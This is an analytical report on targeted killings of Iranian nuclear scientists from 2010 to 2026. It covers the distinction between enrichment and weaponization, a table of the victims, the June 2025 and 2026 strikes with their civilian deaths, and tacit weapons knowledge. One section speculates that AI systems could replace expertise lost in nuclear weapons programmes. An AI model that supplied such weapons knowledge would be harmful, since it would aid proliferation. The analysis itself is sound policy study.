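# Targeted killing of nuclear scientists and whether AI could replace lost expertise

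## How is killing scientists meant to stop a state from getting the bomb?

Targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody. Such attacks have killed Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010, at first one at a time and later in groups. The group killings came in the June 2025 war, twelve days of fighting that began with Israel's strikes on Iran on 13 June, and in the 2026 war, which began with US and Israeli strikes on 28 February. The purpose is counterproliferation, which means active measures, from sabotage to air strikes, that stop or delay another state's weapons programme.

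States that target an adversary's weapons scientists expect to remove expertise, make the work harder and deter others from doing it. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by two political scientists, describes nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. Whether this works depends on what a weapons programme needs particular people for, which differs considerably between the programme's two halves.

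### Enrichment and weaponization

The first half of making a bomb is getting the material. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope used in both reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, fuel for research reactors can contain 20%, and weapons use about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to all of these levels, so a state can get most of the way to bomb material while running what it describes as a civil programme.

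The other half is weaponization, which means turning weapons-usable material into a working nuclear weapon. This is much harder to pass off as civilian work. In a 2007 estimate on Iran, whose key judgments the Acronym Institute reproduced, US intelligence agencies defined a "nuclear weapons program" as design and weaponization work plus covert uranium work, and excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment.

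Weaponization may not be the half of a bomb program worth attacking. The Carnegie Endowment (2007), a Washington think tank, argued that the biggest technical hurdle was producing the fissile material, not weaponization. But by 2025 Iran had cleared most of that hurdle. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares estimates from before the June 2025 war. US intelligence thought Iran needed one to two weeks to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb, and at least three months to assemble a weapon it could deliver. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, estimated that Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. The two estimates were for different kinds of device, but on the US figures weaponization accounted for most of the remaining time.

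Enrichment and weaponization also depend on people differently. Enrichment requires large plants with thousands of machines, which many engineers and technicians learn to run. Weaponization work in Iran was small and secret. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* argues that a programme so afraid of leaks probably let only a few people know how all the parts were supposed to work together. Israeli planners seem to have thought the same. L'Orient Today, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that Israeli intelligence listed the 100 most prominent Iranian nuclear scientists and then cut the list to about a dozen. Dino Garner, a defence analyst, writes in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* that Israeli intelligence believed possibly fewer than forty people held the combined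 knowledge.

That last number deserves some caution because it comes second-hand from the side that did the killing. It also seems to conflict with the figures that sceptics use. *Overview* (Tobey, 2020), an updated version of a 2012 article, counts hundreds of key people in any nuclear weapons programme, and the two political scientists think thousands more scientists may be working in Iran. Both sets of figures could be right, since thousands of people can know some of the relevant physics while a few dozen know how one country's secret project fits together. The effect of the killings then depends on how quickly someone from the first group can join the second.

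### Iran's programme, and what Iran says about it

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran runs the declared nuclear programme, including enrichment. The history of the military work is less clear. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the agency had information that weapons-related work began in the late 1980s and became an organised weapons effort, the Amad Plan, in the early 2000s under the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran wound it down in late 2003. Fakhrizadeh later founded the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials as SPND, which outside analysts regard as the Amad Plan's successor.

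Universities link these bodies. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, all eleven senior scientists whom the Israeli military named as killed in June 2025 had links to SPND, and ten held known university posts, five of them at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. A professorship gave a weapons specialist a public career and a supply of students. The institute also describes a 2016 agreement between a branch of Islamic Azad University and a body that the institute considers a front for SPND, covering joint research, laboratory equipment and the recruitment of postgraduates. Records of meetings in 2003, which Israel stole from a Tehran archive in 2018, show that Amad leaders planned to divide their work into open and hidden parts without cutting staff. The IAEA was more cautious about the later period, assessing that some relevant activities continued after 2003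 but not as part of a coordinated effort.

Iran denies that any of this amounted to a weapons programme. In 2015 it confirmed much of what the agency had learned about the organisations involved, but it denied that there had been a coordinated weapons programme or that the Amad Plan had been part of one. Ali Khamenei, supreme leader until his death in a US-Israeli strike on 28 February 2026, repeatedly denied that Iran was building a bomb, according to CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026). Iranian officials still cite his religious ruling against such weapons. His son and successor has not overturned it, and in November 2026 the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed, though he acknowledged a domestic argument over changing it, according to Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026).

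US intelligence agreed with part of this. In March 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the programme he suspended in 2003, although pressure on him to do so had probably grown (ODNI 2025). Israeli officials, working from much of the same intelligence, were more alarmed by signs of new weapons-related research. On the American reading, Iran was a threshold state, able to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but not yet doing so, and the killings targeted its ability to build one later. Their effect is therefore hard to measure, because a country whose leaders have not ordered a bomb will not produce one even if its scientists live.

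### Two kinds of knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and others can use without being taught in person. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by practice and pass on mainly by working together. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which also appears in Al Majalla's article on the killings, *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*. Someone who has memorised a manual that names the parts and explains the brakes will still fall off. The article also gives the example of a centrifuge plant, where an engineer can learn what to build from a diagram but learns why it keeps failing through decades of experience.

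The leaders of the Amad Plan worried about both kinds of knowledge. In the 2003 meetings the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi urged colleagues to gather and document all their scientific records, and also said that they should not lose good staff. Israel has targeted both as well. In June 2025 it killed scientists and destroyed a copy of the weapons archive, apparently in the basement of SPND's headquarters. One hidden copy is enough to preserve a document, but preserving a skill takes a living person who has it, preferably one who is still teaching. Historians and sociologists disagree about how much of weapons work is tacit, and much of the case for killing scientists depends on the answer.

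### Four ways a killing could slow a programme

The most direct effect is that the programme loses what the dead person knew. This only causes delay if the programme still needs that knowledge and can't get it from a colleague, former student or document. Tobey thinks attackers will often misjudge whether it is still needed, because they have to predict which skills the next technical problem will require. Seniority is a poor guide, since in a mature programme the technicians who operate the machinery may be harder to do without than the famous physicists. The eleven scientists on Israel's list had an average age of 60, so they had more experience to lose than younger colleagues but had also had longer to pass it on. In *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, Agahi (2026) argues that a killing does not erase what an expert has already taught.

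If the killings were setting the programme back through lost knowledge, survivors would be repeating experiments it had already done or failing at steps it had once mastered. They might also look for specialists abroad, but that alone would be weak evidence. Al Majalla reports that scientists connected to SPND had already made at least two covert visits to Russian military research institutions in 2024, before the mass killings.

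A killing can also do damage by removing a manager who coordinates the separate parts of a programme. Secrecy makes this loss worse, because specialists who are forbidden to talk to one another depend on whoever is allowed to talk to all of them. In *Assassination as Non-Proliferation*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) considers the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs. He argues that if Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had died in 1943 or 1944, the project would probably not have had a weapon ready by August 1945, because they carried much unwritten knowledge about the whole programme and kept up the morale of thousands. Their deaths would have mattered less in 1941, when others might have taken their places, or in July 1945, when the work was nearly done.

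Tobey asks the same question about General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, and concludes that the army would very likely have found another hard-driving manager. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Groves's authority came with his post, which the army could give to someone else, whereas much of what made Oppenheimer valuable was in his head. Six of the eleven scientists on Israel's list had been senior managers at SPND, but their job titles do not settle whether they were more like Groves or more like Oppenheimer. If teams that still had their own experts and equipment produced work that did not fit together, or waited months for decisions, that would be evidence that the loss mattered. A successor taking over within weeks, without delays to the work, would be evidence against.

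The third route is fear, which works on people the attacker never touches, so in principle a few deaths could have a large effect. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Israel used social media during the June 2025 war to threaten a far larger group of scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informants. An Iranian official replied that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, though an official would say this whether or not it was true. The two political scientists note that killings may also have the opposite effect, since the public may come to see the dead as martyrs and the government may gain support for redoubling its efforts.

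Resignations, refused posts, defections and able students leaving nuclear subjects would all show that fear was keeping people out of nuclear work. University enrolment is the easiest of these to count, but it is not a very good test. A secret project may need only a few dozen recruits from a much larger pool of graduates, so it could still fill its posts after a sharp fall in applications. It could also lose the five people it most wanted without any change in total enrolment.

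Finally, survivors have to spend time and effort on staying alive. Al Majalla reports that after the June 2025 killings Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to secure villas in Tehran and on the northern coast, and replaced those who taught at universities. Nobody has published a measure of how much work they lost as a result. Precautions alone need not cripple a project. The Manhattan Project succeeded even though Groves forbade Fermi to walk alone in the evening or to drive without an escort to a laboratory twenty miles away. Signs that security was causing serious delay would be laboratories moving repeatedly, specialists no longer meeting, or hunts for informers that took good people off the job. Taking scientists out of the classroom may do slower damage, since it interrupts the teaching that passes on tacit knowledge. Tobey warns that the threat also has drawbacks for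 the attacker, because a threatened programme guards its secrets better and has a reason, or a pretext, to keep its experts away from international inspectors.

Few outsiders can see any of these signs. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the June 2025 strikes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), updated in October, describes the programme's status as unclear. Air strikes also hit laboratories in the same weeks that the scientists died, so even an observer who knew that a project had stalled would have trouble telling whether the cause was the loss of its chief specialist or the damage to its laboratory.

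### Where AI comes in

When Tobey and Wellerstein first wrote about these killings in 2012, a state replaced a lost expert by finding or training another. AI systems that can explain technical literature, write software and carry out calculations might offer a partial substitute that cannot be assassinated. If a surviving engineer can get from an AI some of what a dead colleague used to supply, the state loses less knowledge from the killing. The substitution should be easiest for explicit knowledge, which an AI can learn from text, and harder for skills that people acquire through hands-on work.

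AI does much less about the other three effects. Software could help a new manager keep track of a complicated project, but it would not give that manager authority over rival departments or the trust of frightened staff. It also cannot protect recruits from assassination or free scientists from living in hiding under guard. AI could reduce the number of specialists a programme has to recruit and protect, but only indirectly, by replacing enough of the lost expertise.

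## Which Iranian scientists were killed from 2010 to 2026, and how?

The table lists 21 Iranian nuclear scientists and heads of military research who died in attacks between January 2010 and early April 2026. Israel has openly claimed responsibility for 13 of these deaths, all since June 2025. The last three entries are the least certain, because little is public about the men or the strikes that killed them.

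| Date | Name | Field and post | Method | Basis for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2010 | Masoud Alimohammadi | Physics; professor, University of Tehran | Bomb on a parked motorcycle | Iran and, reportedly, Western officials blamed Israel |
| 29 November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineering; professor, Shahid Beheshti University | Bomb on his car | As above |
| 23 July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineering; postgraduate student and security researcher | Gunmen on motorcycles | As above |
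| 11 January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Gas separation; researcher | Bomb on his car | As above |
| 27 November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Physics; founder of SPND | Remotely operated machine gun | Iran blamed Israel |
| 13 June 2025 | Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | Nuclear engineering; former head of the Atomic Energy Organization | Strike in Tehran | Israel claimed it |
| 13 June 2025 | Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi | Physics; president, Islamic Azad University | Strike in Tehran | Israel claimed it |
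| 13 June 2025 | Abdolhamid Minouchehr | Reactor physics; head of nuclear engineering, Shahid Beheshti University | Strike in Tehran | Israel claimed it |
| 13 June 2025 | Ahmadreza Zolfaghari | Nuclear engineering; professor, Shahid Beheshti University | Strike in Tehran | Israel claimed it |
| 13 June 2025 | Amir Hossein Feghhi | Nuclear engineering; professor and deputy head of the Atomic Energy Organization | Strike in Tehran | Israel claimed it |
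| 13 June 2025 | Akbar Motalebizadeh | Chemistry; former head of an SPND group | Strike in Tehran | Israel claimed it |
| 13 June 2025 | Mansour Asgari | Physics; professor, Imam Hossein University | Strike in Tehran | Israel claimed it |
| 13 June 2025 | Saeed Borji | Materials and explosives; SPND specialist | Strike in Tehran | Israel claimed it |
| 13 June 2025 | Ali Bakouei | Nuclear physics; professor, Tarbiat Modares University | Strike in Tehran | Israel claimed it |
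| June 2025 | Asghar Hashemitabar | Defence science; specialist at a group that did research for SPND | Israeli attack | Israel claimed it |
| 24 June 2025 | Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber | Explosives; head of an SPND group | Strike in Gilan province | Israel claimed it |
| 28 February 2026 | Hossein Jabal Amelian | Chairman of SPND | Strike in Tehran | Israel claimed it |
| 28 February 2026 | Reza Mozaffari-Nia | Former chairman of SPND | Strike in Tehran | Israel claimed it |
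| 25 March 2026 | Hossein Zaki Dizaji | Nuclear engineering; professor, Imam Hossein University | Strike in Tehran | Presumed Israeli |
| March 2026 | Mohammad Reza Kia | Nuclear engineering; former doctoral candidate, Amirkabir University | Wartime attack | Presumed Israeli |
| Late March or early April 2026 | Ali Fouladvand | Head of research at SPND | Strike on a building | Presumed Israeli |

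### Bombs and gunmen, 2007 to 2012

Some accounts start the series earlier, with Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a professor at Shiraz University and an expert in electromagnetism, who died on 15 January 2007. The first reports attributed his death to fumes from a faulty gas fire. Within three weeks Stratfor, an American private intelligence company, citing sources close to Israeli intelligence, claimed that he had long been a Mossad target and had died of radiation poisoning. In 2014 his sister, in an interview arranged by an Iranian opposition group, accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of murdering him because he refused to work on enrichment for weapons. Nobody seems to have produced evidence showing which account is true.

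Two published totals presumably include Hosseinpour, because each is one higher than the number of undisputed cases for its period. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six scientists killed before June 2025. *The 9 Iranian Nuclear Scientists Israel Has Eliminated* (2025), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, counts five between 2007 and 2012.

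A remote-controlled bomb on a motorcycle beside his car killed Alimohammadi on the morning of 12 January 2010, as he left his home in northern Tehran for work. He had published on quantum field theory and particle physics, which are far from weapons work. The records that place him among the Amad Plan's leaders surfaced only after Israel stole the archive in 2018.

On 29 November 2010, motorcyclists attached bombs to two cars in Tehran at almost the same moment. One bomb killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer at Shahid Beheshti University, and injured his wife. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who taught at the same university, was in the other car with his wife. He heard something knock against the car, saw a motorbike and guessed there was a bomb. He stopped and told her to get out, and both survived with injuries. In 2011 he became head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran.

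On 23 July 2011, gunmen on motorcycles shot Darioush Rezaeinejad five times outside his home, killing him and wounding his wife. The couple had just collected their daughter from kindergarten. Rezaeinejad was a postgraduate student of electrical engineering at K. N. Toosi University, close to defending his thesis, and also worked at a national security research facility. Early reports wrongly described him as a physics professor called Darioush Rezaei. On 11 January 2012, one day before the second anniversary of Alimohammadi's death, attackers killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who researched membranes for separating gases, by sticking a magnetic bomb to his car as he went to work.

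Iran blamed Israel, the United States and at times Britain for these attacks. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, categorically denied any American involvement in the killings. Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement.

Much of the evidence Iran made public was confessions. In January 2011 it announced the arrest of ten Iranians over Alimohammadi's murder, and state television showed one of them, Majid Jamali Fashi, confessing that he had acted for Mossad after training in Tel Aviv. Iran executed him in May 2012, and Western intelligence officials have reportedly accepted his confession as genuine. Other confessions are more doubtful. Iranian media also named Maziyar Ebrahimi as one of the killers, but the authorities later cleared him, and he told the BBC that Iran had tortured him into confessing to spying. Arash Kerhadkish said under interrogation that he had attached the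 bombs to both Shahriari's and Ahmadi Roshan's cars, but given Ebrahimi's experience, that confession is very weak evidence by itself.

Evidence other than the confessions also points to Israel. Western intelligence services and US officials reportedly confirmed the Israeli connection. An Israeli intelligence source told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the Rezaeinejad shooting was the first public operation under Mossad's new chief, Tamir Pardo. These sources were anonymous, but they had less reason than Iran's interrogators to invent an Israeli operation.

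### The pause and the killing of Fakhrizadeh

The killings then stopped for almost nine years. Israel reportedly ended the campaign in 2013 under diplomatic pressure from the United States, which was trying to negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear work. But Ahmadi Roshan, the last victim before the pause, had died about a year or more earlier, so the pressure may have prolonged a pause that began for some other reason. Moshe Ya'alon, while Israel's defence minister, said that Israel preferred to stop Iran through sanctions but should be able to defend itself in the end. The negotiations led to the nuclear agreement of 2015, which Donald Trump abandoned in 2018.

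On 27 November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as he travelled by car near Damavand, outside Tehran. He had founded SPND and was by far the most senior victim up to then. Mohammad Javad Zarif, the foreign minister, pointed to Israel. Mahmoud Alavi, the intelligence minister, said that a member of the armed forces had planned the killing, which suggested that the attackers had inside help.

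AI may have had a part in the attack, but the evidence is thin. Garner, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes the gun as "AI-assisted", smuggled into Iran and operated from thousands of miles away. He qualifies this with "allegedly", gives no source and doesn't explain what the AI did. Other accounts mention only remote control, including the Washington Post's investigation of the killings, *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026), and the Associated Press report in Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). Even in Garner's account somebody was operating the gun. The software may have helped with the aim, but nothing he writes suggests that it chose the target.

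In the 1990s Fakhrizadeh, Alimohammadi, Shahriari and Abbasi-Davani all worked on a national plan for nuclear development that involved more than 200 experts. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, all four became key leaders of the Amad Plan. After Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020, Abbasi-Davani was the only one of the four still alive. In the spring of 2025 he said on Iranian television that Iran could make nuclear weapons and that he would work on them if asked.

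### Planning the June 2025 strikes

The next attack differed from the earlier ones in almost every respect, and Israel spent a long time preparing it. In November 2024 the Israeli military brought together 120 intelligence and air force officials to choose targets for a war with Iran, according to To Vima's *Inside Operation Narnia, the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn't Pull Off*, which carries a Wall Street Journal account. The plan to kill the scientists, called Operation Narnia, looked far-fetched at that stage. The Times of Israel's *Operation Narnia*, citing the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12, also reports that Israel decided whom to kill that month.

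An Israeli military commander who helped plan the killings described the work in FRONTLINE's *Strike on Iran* (2026), a documentary by the American broadcaster PBS made with the Washington Post. He said his staff cut a list of about a hundred scientists to the most valuable targets, then collected the intelligence needed to strike each man, down to the individual flat. Mekhennet and colleagues report that analysts drew on decades of spying to keep a dossier on each man's work, movements and home.

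Israel also had a new opportunity. It had destroyed some of Iran's best air defences in October 2024. An air force general told the Post that the plans became concrete after the decimation of Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah and the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria in December 2024. If he is right, officials had drawn up the target list before they could be confident of using it.

Israel targeted the scientists at home because the earlier victims had mostly been killed on their way to or from work. A senior Israeli official told Channel 12 that the scientists apparently thought they were safe indoors. Striking them all at once would leave no time for a warning. Diplomacy also helped maintain surprise. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June, and Israeli and US officials encouraged press stories about a rift between their governments, although the US government already knew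 that Israel had decided to attack.

American and Israeli intelligence officials believed the men on the list were working on how to turn fissile material into a weapon. Since 2023, the CIA had collected intelligence that SPND researchers were looking for quicker ways to build one if Khamenei ever gave permission. But Mossad and the CIA agreed that Iran had not started to build a bomb.

### What happened on 13 June and afterwards

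The strikes began at about 3:21 a.m. on 13 June. One of the first killed Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a physicist and the president of Islamic Azad University, when it hit his sixth-floor flat in a Tehran block called the Professors Complex. Mekhennet and colleagues confirmed that the strike also killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. FRONTLINE interviewed the microbiologist Iraj Rasooli, a neighbour three floors below. He said that everything from the ninth floor down to the third was destroyed and that he had lost his daughter, his son-in-law and a grandson. Rasooli had known Tehranchi as a physicist and university head, and did not know that Israel considered him important to a weapons project.

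Investigators could not identify the weapon used at the Professors Complex, where the blast had roughly the force of a 500-pound bomb. Tehranchi's brother showed reporters photographs of what seemed to be fragments with part numbers, but Trevor Ball of Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, could not trace the numbers. Ball thought a ballistic or cruise missile was more likely than a shorter-range weapon, but the experts he asked could not tell from the damage whether the weapon was launched from an aircraft or from the ground.

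The attacks were not quite as simultaneous as Israeli accounts suggest. Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the 2010 car bomb, died in a separate strike up to two hours after the one on Tehranchi. The Institute for Science and International Security places both deaths in the same building, but the Post and PBS reporters treat them as separate strikes. Their version seems more reliable because they visited Tehranchi's building and tried to verify each site. If they are right, it is unclear why no warning reached Abbasi-Davani in time. Two nuclear engineering professors, Abdolhamid Minouchehr and Ahmadreza Zolfaghari, died within a few blocks of each other. Mansour Asgari, a physicist, died with his family, according to Tehran Times' *Prominent academic martyred in Israeli air strikes* (2025).

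Israel missed at least one of its targets that night. Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who headed an SPND group working on explosives-related projects, was out when a strike hit his Tehran home and killed his 17-year-old son. Eleven days later, on 24 June, the last day of the war, Israel struck again and killed him at a relative's house in Astaneh-ye Ashrafiyeh, about 200 miles from the capital. A resident said he had gone there to mourn his son. Mekhennet and colleagues verified fifteen civilian deaths there, including four children, and found two houses flattened.

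Other strikes hit scientists' homes between those dates. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, records an alleged Israeli drone strike on a flat in Gisha Street, Tehran, on 20 June that killed a reported nuclear scientist and his wife and injured their daughter. The date and place match the death of Isar Tabatabai Ghomsheh, a nuclear engineer. A source told BBC News that the flat was a safe house with several guards inside, so moving scientists out of their own homes evidently did not always protect them. Another strike, in the Narmak district, destroyed the home of Sadati Armaki, a professor at Shahid Beheshti University whom Airwars describes as a nuclear physicist. According to an account Airwars collected, he told his wife a few hours before the explosion that it would be better not to come to their house that night.

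The Post and Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes on scientists. "Casualties" can include the wounded, but most of the 71 probably died, since the investigators worked partly from death notices, cemetery records and funeral coverage. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Post that limiting harm to civilians had been a major consideration in the planning.

### Nine, eleven, fourteen or nineteen

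Published counts of the nuclear scientists killed in June 2025 range from nine to about twenty. Most of the difference comes from when each count ended and the definition of "nuclear scientist" used.

The lowest figure, nine, is the safest because both sides reported it. On 14 June Israel's military, the IDF (2025), named nine scientists it had killed in the opening strikes, and Iranian state television also counted nine that day, according to AFP's *Iran*. The IDF later added Seddighi Saber and Asghar Hashemitabar, a specialist at a group that did research for SPND, which brought its list to eleven. Channel 12's figure of ten dates from the days in between.

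Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, gave a higher number. He told the Associated Press on 23 June that Israeli strikes had killed at least 14 physicists and nuclear engineers, all of whom he said were personally involved in making a weapon. Seddighi Saber died the next day, so Zarka's total could have included at most ten of the IDF's eleven. He must have counted at least four people who are not on the IDF's list, and the published interview does not name them. Israel's Channel 9 called Seddighi Saber the seventeenth to be killed, according to Global Village Space's *Iranian nuclear scientist and his family killed in Israeli attack*.

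The fullest count, from the Institute for Science and International Security on 15 July 2025, lists 19 people, eleven from the IDF's list and eight more from Iranian media. The institute found no evidence linking those eight to SPND or the Amad Plan, but it found very little about them at all. One of them, Tabatabai Ghomsheh, had published some work relevant to centrifuge plants. Another was an antenna specialist, and a third was a chemical engineer who had worked on turbine blades. The eight also include the wife of a scientist on the IDF's list and an AI researcher who seems to have died because a building across from his home exploded. The institute could not establish the identity of a man named Zakerian Amiri. It found a specialist in international relations with that name, but an Iranian government letter described a 33-year-old AI researcher.

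Nineteen is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many scientists and other academics died, but it is too high for weapons scientists alone. Eleven is a better estimate for them, although the obvious problem is that Israel drew up the list. It could be slightly low, since Iran put guards in Tabatabai Ghomsheh's flat, probably because it thought somebody might want to kill him.

Merging lists without checking for variant spellings can also inflate a count. The man the institute calls Amir Hossein Feghhi appears as "Amir Hassan Fakhahi" in the IDF's statement and as "Faghahi" in FDD's.

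### The eleven men on Israel's list

The Institute for Science and International Security identified nine of the eleven as former scientists or engineers in Amad, the old weapons effort, and all eleven had ties to SPND. Their ages averaged 60 but varied widely. Zolfaghari was 69, while Feghhi, the youngest, was born in 1978. FDD says Feghhi was one of a small group of computation experts in the Amad Plan. If so, he was about 25 when Iran wound it down, five years before he finished his doctorate.

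Six of the eleven had worked on explosives and at least three on nuclear computer simulation. Others had experience with missiles or with buying equipment abroad for the programme. At least three had earned doctorates in Russia.

The evidence that they worked on weapons varies a lot. Papers from the stolen archive place Abbasi-Davani, Tehranchi, Asgari, Motalebizadeh and Borji in the Amad Plan. The United States had sanctioned those five, as well as Seddighi Saber and Hashemitabar, before the war. In most cases it cited work for SPND or Amad, but it sanctioned Abbasi-Davani over his time at the Atomic Energy Organization. In 2011, Iran had told IAEA inspectors they could not question Hashemitabar.

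The public case is weaker for Minouchehr, Zolfaghari, Feghhi and Bakouei. It rests largely on unnamed Western government sources who spoke to FDD and on the institute's reading of academic papers. Most of those papers deal with reactors, radiation or materials, and the institute argues that some of the same methods could help with weapons work. That is plausible, but it would also be true of the work of nuclear engineers in many countries. The governments that passed information to FDD may well have better evidence that they can't publish.

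Iranian officials reject this description. Mohammad Eslami, head of the Atomic Energy Organization, told FRONTLINE that the dead were university lecturers who had worked in labs and classrooms and not for his organisation. At least part of this is hard to accept, since Abbasi-Davani once headed the organisation and both FDD and the institute list Feghhi as a deputy head. Tehranchi's brother said the physicist had worked on electromagnetics, not nuclear science.

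Three of the scientists on the list, Minouchehr, Zolfaghari and Feghhi, taught at Shahriari's university and had published papers with him. Israel killed them fifteen years after it killed Shahriari with a bomb in 2010.

### The wider campaign of 2026

Iran had moved surviving scientists into secure housing after the June 2025 war, but the men who ran SPND were more exposed. The 2026 war began on 28 February with strikes on several places in Tehran where senior defence officials had gathered. The IDF (2026) announced the same day that it had killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, SPND's chairman, and Reza Mozaffari-Nia, a former chairman. It also killed the defence minister, Aziz Nasirzadeh, whose responsibilities included SPND. Khamenei, who would have had to authorise a bomb, died that day too.

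That announcement includes Ali Shamkhani, Khamenei's security adviser. FDD had reported him dead in June 2025 based on Israel's claim, which shows that wartime claims can be unreliable.

The Jerusalem Post reported that on 3 March 2026 Israel struck Min Zadai, a partly underground complex where, according to the IDF, scientists were developing key components for weapons. On 12 March Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israel had killed a senior nuclear scientist and targeted several others, and on 24 March he said that it had killed two more. DefenseMirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) reports both statements but names none of the three. It also lists scientists "reported killed in recent months" who had died in June 2025, so readers could mistakenly count them among the 2026 deaths.

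A strike in Tehran on 25 March killed Hossein Zaki Dizaji, a nuclear engineer and professor at Imam Hossein University, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guards. *Before winding down the war*, a CNN report by Salem and Shalev from early April 2026, describes two more cases. The first is Mohammad Reza Kia, who was a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering at Amirkabir University from 2010 to 2017. His funeral took place in late March in Asara, a small mountain city in the north, under banners that called him a martyr, and his mother said in a short video that he had died in an attack. The reporters could find little else about him except a few research papers and an inactive social media page. A few days after the funeral, a strike on a building 300 miles away killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, the head of research at SPND.

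Unlike Fouladvand, Kia was not the sort of target that Israel might have chosen in 2025, because he had no known senior post and was still a student long after the Amad Plan had ended. One obscure case can't prove a change of policy, but an Israeli security source described such a change to CNN. The source said that every link in the nuclear production chain was a target, from the people in laboratories to the factories that supplied them. The source also named libraries, archives, chemical labs and "the ranks that could replace them". Salem and Shalev also report that Israel was hitting particular university departments and appeared to have taken the lead, ahead of the United States, in killing even low-level figures.

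The short target list of 2025 rested on the belief that a few people held the important knowledge. Killing junior staff and destroying libraries only makes sense if killing those few people was not enough, or if Israel expected junior staff to replace them. During the June 2025 war, Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons analyst based in Geneva, had wondered aloud to the Associated Press whether the killing would extend to physics students.

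Damage to universities in 2026 fits the source's description, though it does not show what each strike targeted. The Yeshiva World's *Israel, US Targeted Iran's Nuclear Weaponization, Not Enrichment, New Analysis Shows* reports that the Institute for Science and International Security's analysis of satellite images found research universities with links to weaponization among the targets. An official at Iran's science ministry said the attacks damaged 44 scientific and higher-education centres, at a cost of about $1.9 billion, according to Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, and the figures cover buildings of every kind, most of which may have been unrelated to nuclear research.

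Nobody seems to have published a list for 2026 comparable to the one for June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded in May that the strikes had killed important weaponization personnel, but Vilches Arguello's *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (2026) gives no number from its assessment. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran announced a deal to halt the war on 15 June. In October, Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) honoured the scientists and academics killed in both wars but gave no total.

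Five named scientists were killed in 2026, if the two SPND chairmen are counted. The three unnamed victims Netanyahu mentioned could raise the total to eight, but they may include people already counted, such as Kia. Garner writes that "dozens" of nuclear weapons scientists were killed over the two wars, but he cites no source. The named cases from both wars total only 16, or 24 with all eight people whom the institute could not connect to weapons work. The true number may be higher, since Salem and Shalev describe the dead scientists as "countless" and both governments have reasons to keep some names secret.

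## How much weapons knowledge exists only in people?

How much Iran lost through these deaths depends partly on how much of the victims' knowledge was also recorded in files or known to colleagues. The best-known argument that a lot of weapons knowledge exists only in people comes from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh. They published it in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1995, and MacKenzie reprinted it in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They wanted to test the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb, and were not writing about assassination.

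### The case for uninvention

If all weapons knowledge were explicit, the common belief that it cannot be lost would be right, because too many copies of the relevant physics exist to destroy. Tacit knowledge is more fragile, because skills decay when people stop using them and die out if nobody teaches them to a new generation. So if weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, after a long enough break, perhaps two generations, engineers could not rely on the surviving documents alone and would have to reinvent part of what their predecessors knew. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for evidence of that dependence in the history of the first bombs, in interviews with weapons designers and in the experience of other countries.

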